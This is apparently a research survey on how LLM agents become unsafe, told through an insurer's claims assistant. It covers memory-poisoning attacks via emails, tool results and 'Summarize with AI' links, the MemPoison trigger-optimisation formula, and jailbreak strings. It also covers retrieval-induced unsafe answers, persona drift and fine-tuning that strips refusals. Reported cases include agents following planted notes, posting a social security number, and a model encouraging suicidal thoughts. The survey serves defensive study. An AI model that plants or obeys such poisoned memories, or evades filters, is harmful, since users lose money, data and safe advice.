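A planted memory has to pass through three stages, which Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, call writing, retrieval and utilization. The chance of harm in one later session is

P(harm) = P(stored) · P(retrieved | stored) · P(used | retrieved)

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant stores the booking site's line half the time, retrieves it in 60% of the traveller's later claims once it is stored, and follows it in 40% of those. The chance that any particular later refund is misdirected is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%.

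The attacker needs the assistant to store the line only once. With r for the chance of retrieval and u for the chance of use, the probability of at least one diverted refund in n later claims is

P(at least one) = P(stored) · [1 − (1 − r · u)ⁿ]

| Later claims | Chance of at least one diverted refund | Average number of diverted refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 47% | 1.2 |
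| 30 | 50% | 3.6 |

The chance levels off at 50% because the assistant stored the line in only half of cases. The middle column assumes that, once the line is in memory, each claim independently has the same chance of harm. The averages also assume the same chance for each claim, but not independence.

Rates for separate stages can mislead if researchers measure them on different versions of the text. Zang and colleagues found that rewriting planted texts to make them easier to retrieve cut the share that agents stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. Storage also changes the wording, and the retriever found 93.1% of the texts when the researchers inserted them directly but 77.9% after the memory system had processed them.

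### From direct access to ordinary email

Research on memory poisoning largely starts with AgentPoison, a 2024 trigger attack that also appears in tests of corpus poisoning. It was designed for an attacker who can write directly to the agent's memory. Few outsiders have that access, so later researchers looked for ways to make the agent write the poisoned entry itself.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe GhostWriter, an attack that needs only an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the message falsely says that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the address and later uses it when the user asks it to write to that colleague. Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five agent designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents stored the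 planted information about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

ExpeL was the most resistant design, with rates as low as 28%. It treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than as established facts, which probably makes a false statement less influential.

GhostWriter did much worse when Zang and colleagues ran it as a comparison for their own attack, PipePoison. On three memory systems, agents stored its text 34% to 54% of the time and acted on it 27% to 39% of the time. This may be partly because each store already held 1,000 genuine memories, including the correct answers, whereas Torres and colleagues had filled theirs with one simulated working week. Researchers may also put less effort into a rival's attack than into their own. PipePoison succeeded 73.4% of the time on average, but the attacker had tuned it on a private copy of each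 target's setup.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

Many memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and reword them. This can stop an attack from working if it depends on an exact trigger. The system may drop the trigger as noise, change its wording, or store it separately from the false statement.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the AgentPoison attack on a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine memories. Their attacker could only converse with the agent, so they adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation. The adapted attack succeeded 43% to 72% of the time when the memory store kept text verbatim, but at most 2% of the time with Mem0, which extracts facts.

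MemPoison, their own attack, ties the trigger and the false statement together in one sentence, so that the system tends to keep both. The trigger resembles a proper name, which models usually copy unchanged when they reword a text. An attacker also chooses the trigger t so that sentences containing it have similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary text:

minimise over t: β · avg ‖eᵢ − μ‖² + γ · avg max(0, δ − ‖eᵢ − cₙ‖)

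Here eᵢ is the embedding of a sentence that contains the trigger, μ is the mean of these embeddings, and the cₙ are the centres of clusters of ordinary text. The first term pulls the trigger embeddings together. The second penalises any that come closer than δ to ordinary text, and β and γ set the balance between the two terms. A question that contains the trigger then retrieves the poisoned memory, while other questions rarely do.

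With one poisoned entry, MemPoison succeeded 91% to 95% of the time against Mem0 and 77% to 90% against two other selective systems. Accuracy on questions without the trigger hardly fell, so the insurer's routine tests would probably miss the entry. The attacker still needs a way into a memory that the victim's agent uses, such as a document the agent reads or a store that several people share. If the insurer kept one memory for all its customers, any customer could plant a note that affected the others.

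### What the agent's design changes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to compare the agents OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For each case, they checked whether the agent stored the planted message and, if it did, whether a related request in a new session led the agent to act on it.

| What the planted text does | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw then acted on it | HERMES stored it | HERMES then acted on it |
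|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Asks it to save something once the user says "yes" or similar | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
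| Adds a harmful step to a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The study's headline success rate of 50.46% is the average for storage alone. Multiplying the rates for the two steps for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and automatically loads what it saved, which is useful on long projects but helps the attacker at both steps. The benchmark is less realistic for email, chat and web pages, because the researchers pasted those texts into the context and labeled them as untrusted.

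A false precedent can also work as a jailbreak. In an example from *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), planted notes describe automatic uploads as the user's habit. When someone later asks the agent to post each line of a file publicly, the notes make the request look routine, and the agent posts every line, including a social security number.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems over 155 long series of tasks. The planted text normally appeared once, in a tool result during the first task, and the agent then carried on with ordinary work. These are the results for the 93 series that each stayed within one field, such as banking or travel, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model:

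| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Series with at least one such task | The same, with an optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
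| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the text, so the differences between them came mostly from later stages. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns short facts about how people and things are related, and those often omit the planted instruction. A second model optimised the text by repeatedly rewriting it after practice runs with each memory system. With Letta, the rewriting raised the share of retrievals that led the agent to obey from 24% to 64%.

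Letta's results also contradict the independence assumption. If each later task had an independent 15.3% chance of harm, a series with just two later tasks would have a 28% chance of at least one failure. The measured rate was 16.7%, even though most series were longer. The failures must therefore have clustered, with the planted text working repeatedly in a few series and never in the rest. For the insurer, clustering would mean fewer affected customers, but each of them could lose several refunds.

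When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the record of that session may also become a poisoned entry, which would remain if the original were deleted. With A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that returned poisoned entries included at least one of these later copies, and the share rose to 63% with optimised text.

Genuine memories make a planted one less effective. Yang and colleagues filled the stores with about 50 harmless conversations before some of the tests, and the agent then obeyed the planted memory less often with every memory system. It never obeyed with Letta, and with Memora it obeyed in only 5.3% of later tasks, though these were spread over 45% of the series. A new customer's nearly empty memory may therefore be easier to poison than a long-time user's.

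### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found that some companies already try to influence assistants' memories by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prompt contained in the link, and part of that prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools for making them are available.

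The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describe the aim as influence over time rather than immediate exploitation. A luggage repairer, for example, could use such a button to make the assistant recommend its shop to customers with cracked suitcases. A customer would have little reason to suspect that a click weeks earlier had affected the advice.

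The count shows that companies are trying this, but it doesn't measure how often assistants saved the instructions or changed their recommendations. The experiments with MPBench and MemoryDojo make it plausible that some attempts succeeded, although they tested other agents and much of the text they planted had different purposes.

### Filters and records of origin

Filters for hidden instructions catch only some memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to look for injections. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The researchers adapted three of the filters to detect memory attacks, but none of these versions caught more than 62% of all attacks. In the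 GhostWriter tests, PromptArmor caught 85% of the bluntly worded emails and 6% of the politely worded ones.

Screening entries for odd wording more clearly reduces accuracy on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues used a perplexity filter to reject unusual text before storage. At the strictest setting, the MemPoison attack still succeeded 40% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting, because the filter also discarded genuine memories.

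An agent can instead record where each candidate memory came from and take that into account before storing it. Torres and colleagues built this into a defence called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a language model scores a candidate's usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o) from 0 to 1. Fixed rules then calculate

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t · (1 − o)

The software stores the candidate if its usefulness exceeds 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the software rejects it. A preference has a type score of only 0.5, so the booking site's line about refunds would have a vulnerability of 0.4. If the model rated that line essential for later tasks, the software would store it even with a reliability of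 0. This weakness is consistent with the test results, in which even the best combinations of model and agent stored about 70% of the politely worded attacks.

The strictest setting rejects anything that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and a second model checks the first one's judgment. This setting reduced the share of attacks stored to 15% on average with three of the models, but the small Llama model let through 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a check on each memory at retrieval, after which complete attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time with the three stronger models and 20% of the time with Llama.

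The defence reduced measured usefulness only slightly. With A-Mem, a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04. However, the test covered one simulated working week, and the extra model calls take time and money. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so an attack adapted to it could do considerably better.

The choice of model for writing memories may matter as much as the rules. MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate system handled storage, but only 12% of the time in a test on HERMES, where Claude also decided what to store. The two tests differed in other ways, but Claude stored the poison in only 20% of the HERMES cases, so most of the failed attacks there failed because the poison never reached memory.

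A record of origin also has to be correct. The prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. AM-Sentry's middle setting gives the user's statements an origin score of 1, so even a direct order in that prompt to remember a company would have a vulnerability of 0.

### Approval, expiry and quarantine

The insurer could require a person to approve each memory before the assistant stores it. None of these studies tests this, but in MPBench, planted text that waited for the user to say "yes" to something was among the most likely to enter memory on both agents. A customer who is used to agreeing may not read a vague question, so an approval request would have to show the exact note and its source. If employees spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 notes a day, approval would take more than five and a half hours, so the insurer might reserve it for notes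 that affect payments or access to records.

Expiry limits how many later sessions a poisoned note can reach. In the example with invented figures, deleting the note after three claims instead of ten would reduce the chance of a diverted refund from 47% to 28%, but the customer would have to repeat her genuine preferences more often. These studies don't test expiry by age either. Wang and colleagues tested a system that forgets entries it rates as less important, but MemPoison still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation. Accuracy on genuine questions had fallen to 86% by then, from 94% after 10 rounds. A fixed age limit would be harder to evade through wording, provided that copies keep the original's date. Otherwise, each time the assistant acted on the note, it could create a new copy with a later expiry date.

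Quarantine keeps a memory from an untrusted source but restricts its use. Dash and colleagues recommend it without testing it. The claims assistant might use a quarantined note to find the right booking but never to choose where a refund goes. Quarantining everything from outsiders would make the assistant much less useful, because hotels, airlines and booking sites supply much of what it needs to remember. If a summary combines the customer's words with text from an email, the safe choice is to treat the whole summary as untrusted, and after enough such summaries most of the assistant's memory of her would be in quarantine. The insurer could avoid this by having the assistant summarise her messages separately from the documents she sends.

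## How retrieved text and long use weaken safety without retraining

The claims assistant can become less safe even if nobody plants anything in its corpus or memory and its weights stay the same. Whether a model refuses depends on its whole context, and developers do most of their safety training on short exchanges without documents. That training raises

P(refusal | s ‖ u)

where s stands for the system instructions and u for a harmful message. Once the application adds retrieved passages, the chance that matters is

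P(refusal | s ‖ d₁ ‖ … ‖ dₖ ‖ u)

and nothing guarantees that the two are close.

Suppose a customer asks how to make an old crack in her suitcase look like handling damage. Without retrieval, the model would probably refuse. But the insurer's corpus contains a genuine fraud-prevention guide that teaches staff to recognise faked damage, and the retriever returns it because it covers the same subject. The assistant may then summarise the signs staff look for, which tells her what to avoid.

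### Harmless passages, harmful answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, measured this effect on eleven models. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, drawn from nine existing datasets and covering 16 kinds of risk, from malware to personal financial advice. They asked each question first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The retriever, BM25, searched about 20.5 million paragraphs and ranked them by the words they shared with the question. The researchers used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

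Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, so An and colleagues also checked the passages. They counted a passage as unsafe if two models both flagged it, and a set of five as unsafe if it included at least one such passage. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers:

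| Model | No documents | Five safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
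| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe passages made every model much worse, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The first product makes up more than 80% of the total, so even a perfect filter for unsafe passages would have left the rate at about 7.9%.

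Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model. Gemma-7B looks robust in the table partly because it was bad at using documents. In a separate test, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 3.8% and answered 77.8% correctly, so it could clearly use the documents. Zephyr hardly changed because it was already very unsafe without documents.

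### Why the passages might have this effect

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that the model gave when the retrieved passages were safe, and found two patterns. In some answers, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as in the suitcase example or when it used a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

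An and colleagues suspect that a relevant passage makes a subject look acceptable, and that the learned refusals don't carry over to summarising documents because the task is too unlike the exchanges in safety training. They didn't examine the models' internal values, so this is a hypothesis. The explanation fits their finding that a single passage could change a model's behaviour and that more passages tended to make it worse.

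The instructions may account for part of the increase, because An and colleagues used one instruction for questions without documents and another for questions with them. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference, but adding more passages did, which suggests that the documents themselves matter.

The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The definition of "unsafe" is also broad for an insurer, since it includes tailored legal and financial advice, some of which a claims assistant may be supposed to give.

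### Jailbreaks that fail when documents are added

Retrieval can also hinder attackers. An and colleagues tested GCG, the string-search attack, and AutoDAN, a similar method that produces readable strings, on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. For each model, they chose 50 questions that it refused both with and without documents, and ran each method five times per question.

Jailbreak strings prepared without documents worked well on Llama-3-8B when the context had none, but most failed once passages were added. AutoDAN's strings kept working slightly more often than GCG's, and success rates fell less on Mistral.

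Optimising the string with retrieved passages already in place helped only partly. The attacker optimises a string z for D(x), the passages retrieved by the original question x. But the application searches with the whole message, including z, and the passages it retrieves, D(x ‖ z), may be different. The attacker could repeat the search after every change to the string, but An and colleagues expect this to be slow and say it might never converge.

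The insurer shouldn't count on this as a defence. A precisely tuned string may stop working when the context changes, but An and colleagues didn't test role-play or gradual escalation, which rely on ordinary language, and their experiment was white-box. For the insurer's customers, it matters more that a plain question with no jailbreak succeeded more often against most of the models when documents were present.

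### Separating the answer from the subject

An and colleagues let the retriever choose the passages, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of documents that answer the question from the effect of documents that are only on the same topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents directly and compared four conditions: no documents, a document that contains the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

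They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions. A language model wrote the questions from details in Wikipedia articles, so each answer had a known source. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it.

All five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer, and least often with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B became slightly less safe, though its rate of harmful responses stayed very low, and Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe.

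Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a response contained the particular information that the question asked for. This is a measure of accuracy, and a response can be accurate without the judges rating it harmful:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
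| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The accuracy scores were higher than the harm rates. Some accurate responses described historical events, and others gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only. The judges often did not flag these responses, although Indira Saravanan and Fraser think they should have flagged many of the historical ones.

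The models did well with random documents partly because they were told to answer only from the documents. A model given articles about gardening could truthfully reply that they didn't contain the answer. That reply is safe, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse if it had the information. When the documents did contain the information, every model gave it far more often than it did without documents.

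The random documents also only weakly test whether a long context by itself makes models less safe. In a sample record from the benchmark, the three random documents total about 8,300 characters and the three on-topic ones about 33,900. If other records are similar, the models had much less text to read in the random condition. The result still counts against an earlier claim by Yu and colleagues, whom Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite, that the loss of safety in agents with search hardly depends on what they retrieve.

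### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that a passage containing dangerous information greatly increases harmful answers, and that safe passages can also increase them in at least some models. Qwen behaved much as An and colleagues had described. In one example, its answer began with a statement that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave harmful details from its own training. With random documents, the answer ended after that statement.

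They also agree that the safest models without documents are usually among the safest with them. But Qwen, the third-safest of the five without documents, was the least safe with on-topic documents and with documents that contained the answer.

The main disagreement is over how common the effect of safe passages is. An and colleagues found large increases in eight of eleven models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in only one of five. The later study tested mostly newer models, which may have had better safety training. All five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when given the right document, so poor use of documents can't explain the later study's results.

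The studies also define "safe" differently. An and colleagues counted a passage as safe unless two models both flagged it as harmful. Such a passage could still answer the question, for example by explaining a point of law to someone who wants legal advice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another model to exclude any on-topic document that helped answer the question, even partly. They also left out specialised advice and requests to write harmful content, such as the speech on climate change. In both categories, a harmless source can easily lead to an answer that breaks the rules.

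Their questions may also have left the models less to add from memory. Most of the answers were specific details, and without documents the models got only 6% to 26% of them right, so a model that didn't refuse would often still have lacked the correct answer.

The judges are another likely cause. An and colleagues used one classifier. In the later study, three classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same set of responses, and two of the three pairs agreed only moderately. A summary of an article on explosives is harder to judge than a flat refusal, so the choice of judge probably matters most when documents are present.

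Neither study can show which of these differences matters most. The later one ran each test only once, so small changes such as Phi's could be due to chance. It also tested no closed models, because the questions would have broken their providers' terms, and it used no filters or extra safety instructions. The most useful conclusion for the insurer is that a model's refusal rate without documents doesn't predict its refusal rate with the insurer's own documents, so the insurer has to measure the size of the difference for each model.

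### Conversations that change the model's persona

A long conversation also changes the context, even when the user is not attempting a jailbreak. Safety training teaches a model to write as a helpful, harmless assistant, but the model has also learned to write as many other characters from its training text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies how far models move away from the assistant character, which it calls persona drift.

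They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role they averaged the model's activations. They then calculated the direction from the average role to the model's normal behaviour:

a = (average for the default assistant) − (average of the role averages)

If h is the activation vector for a response, its position along this direction is

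position = (h · a) / |a|

A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end of the direction, the models more readily adopted other identities. Pushing the activations towards that end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour.

Programming, how-to questions and other limited tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and requests for the models to reflect on their inner workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

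An ordinary luggage claim is a limited task, so it should carry little of this risk, but a customer stranded abroad after a death in the family might write very differently. Because that conversation used a simulated user, it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it would happen with real customers.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by keeping activations within their normal range along this direction. They report fewer harmful or bizarre responses and no loss of ability. The insurer could apply this method itself only to a model it hosts.

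### Whether drift keeps growing

Drift does not necessarily get worse with every message. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far models diverge from a reference that stays consistent with the original goal. It uses artificial rewriting tasks and models that play users in τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The divergence tended to level off, and targeted reminders made it settle at a lower level.

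A simplified version of such a process, without its random part, shows why this can happen:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) · dₜ + b

Here dₜ is the drift after t messages, b is the amount each message adds, and r is the share of the drift the model corrects with each message. Drift settles at b/r. If b is 2 and r is 0.2, it settles at 10, and a reminder that raises r to 0.4 halves this to 5. If r is 0, drift grows without limit.

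*Drift No More?* measures how far a model departs from instructions and preferences, so its result doesn't contradict the harmful conversation with Llama. An average can also level off while a few conversations go badly wrong. But the result is evidence that a model doesn't inevitably become less aligned as a conversation gets longer.

Memory that an agent repeatedly rewrites is closer to the case without correction, because each new summary replaces details that could have exposed an error. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several summaries, the agent has noted that the user loves very spicy food. In the insurer's case, "a supervisor waived the receipt for one small claim" could become "receipts can be waived for small claims" and then "small claims need no receipt". The last note would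 weaken a safeguard even though no one had planted it.

Lam and colleagues measure drift as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the current memory and of the truth. If each rewriting adds at most ε to this distance, the drift after T rewritings is at most

T · ε

They propose keeping an unchangeable log of the original events and correcting the memory against it every N rewritings. Apart from any error left by the correction itself, the limit then falls to about

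N · ε

With an ε of 0.002, for example, the upper limit after 300 rewritings is 0.6 without the log and about 0.04 if the agent checks the log every 20 rewritings. Real errors might partly cancel out. The measure is also weak for safety rules, since losing a single "not" may hardly change an embedding. Lam and colleagues present the design as a concept and leave testing to later work.

A rule can also be lost within one long task, when the context fills up and a summary that omits the rule replaces the older parts. To prevent this, the insurer's software can add the full system instructions again after every summary, but a restriction that the customer stated early in the conversation, such as not contacting her employer, could still disappear. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) cites three papers from 2026 on this problem.

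### Seventy-three interactions, or a thousand

The most precise claims about long-running agents come from simulations. *Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath, reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that the task success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drifted. These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels for correct answers. The paper's discussion section mentions financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes only simulated workflows and simulated periods of that length.

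The simulation shows what would happen if agents behaved as its author assumed, but it can't show that real agents deteriorate after 73 interactions, or at all. The same limit applies to the paper's remedies. The most effective single remedy, putting examples of the agent's early behaviour back into its instructions, reduced the simulated drift by 70.4%.

The paper's stability index could still be useful for monitoring. It combines 12 measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

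index = 0.30 · R + 0.25 · T + 0.25 · C + 0.20 · B

R stands for consistent responses, T for stable use of tools and C for coordination between agents. B stands for what the paper calls behavioural boundaries, which cover answer length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index indicates drift if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

The index has serious gaps as a safety alarm. If B fell to 0 while the other groups stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and would not trigger an alarm. The index also compares an agent with its own first 20 interactions, so an agent that wrongly issued refunds from the first day could get a perfect score for consistency.

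Chu's survey gives another figure for the onset of drift, about 1,000 interactions. Chu calls it an order-of-magnitude estimate and credits it to simulations by Lam and colleagues. But the May 2026 version of their paper contains no simulation and no such figure, though an earlier version may have differed. *Agent Drift* doesn't support the figure either, since its median is about 14 times lower.

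Neither number is a sound basis for deciding when the insurer should reset its assistant, and it is also unclear what the insurer would count. One customer might exchange 20 messages with the assistant in a year, while a memory shared by all customers could record more than 1,000 interactions in a morning.

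## How fine-tuning and poisoned training data change a model's safety

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the claims assistant's model on 5,000 transcripts in which its staff settled ordinary claims, so that the assistant picks up their tone and procedures. The transcripts contain nothing harmful. The training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the conversation so far in example i and yᵢ is the reply that the staff member gave. Nearly all of these replies are helpful, and the loss has no term for refusing harmful requests. If a change that makes the staff's replies more likely also makes refusals less likely, nothing in the training resists it. Unlike the effects of retrieved text and long conversations, this change is in the weights.

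### A hundred harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed that fine-tuning can make an aligned model less safe, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals. Ordinary instruction data did less damage, but it still raised the Llama model's share of harmful answers from under 1% to about 16%.

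Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, published in September, used only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They tested two small open models as released, and also after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request:

| Model | Extra safety examples beforehand | Before fine-tuning | After, all weights trained | After, LoRA |
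|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Training all the weights caused the collapse in only 25 updates, and extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. But LoRA, a common method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, left both released models slightly safer than before. The alarming rates therefore depend heavily on the training method.

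Full training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An insurer that tested such a model would probably reject it because of its low score. The LoRA results with 5,000 examples are more relevant to the insurer because Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU, but its rate of unsafe answers rose to 44.8%. Qwen's rate rose only to 9.1%.

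### Why refusals are easy to lose

Research suggests that a model's refusals depend on relatively few directions of change among its billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on luggage claims, which should miss those directions almost entirely, may do so at first but then curve towards them.

A version with one sensitive direction shows the argument. Let d be the distance that the weights have moved in that direction. Near the starting point, the damage to safe behaviour is roughly

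damage ≈ ½ · λ · d²

where λ measures how sharply behaviour changes in that direction. At the start of training d is 0 and isn't growing. But the direction of training changes as the weights move. If it bends towards the sensitive direction with a constant acceleration c, then after training time t

d ≈ ½ · c · t²

and substituting this into the first formula gives

damage ≈ ⅛ · λ · c² · t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a check early in training could find almost none. A defence that only blocks sensitive directions at the first step would miss updates that turn towards those directions later.

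The argument assumes that the original model is already optimal for the safe behaviour, although Springer and colleagues say a weaker condition is enough. It also assumes smooth training and covers only the early part of it. "Damage" here means a fall in the probability of the ideal answers, which isn't the same as a fall in the refusal rate. Most importantly, c must not be zero. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, but they say that calculating this bending for a real model takes too much computation.

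A simpler test measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When all the weights of two small models were trained, the overlap distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it didn't do so clearly with LoRA.

Guo and colleagues locate the failure near the model's output. In their account, the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They measured the balance at the first word of the answer:

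margin = (highest score of a refusal word) − (highest score of a compliance word)

Before fine-tuning, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score near the output. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose more. Starting answers with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000. This fits the earlier finding that refusals depend heavily on an answer's first words. The drop is weaker evidence that the model still recognises harm, since almost any model tends to continue an apology harmlessly.

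Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal values from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin. But the final layer's values almost directly determine the next word, so copying them would probably restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage began.

In both explanations, safety depends on few directions, but the two are hard to reconcile fully. Springer and colleagues' explanation requires the safe model's behaviour to change sharply in those directions. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced sharpness about 100-fold in most layers, and that fine-tuning then increased it 11-fold in the last layer. Their measure is small whenever the model already gives the refusal with near certainty, so the later increase could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026),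 in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, note that other researchers could not cleanly separate changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If those researchers are right, no method can protect one completely without restricting the other.

### Copying answers or learning from results

The loss described at the start of this section comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

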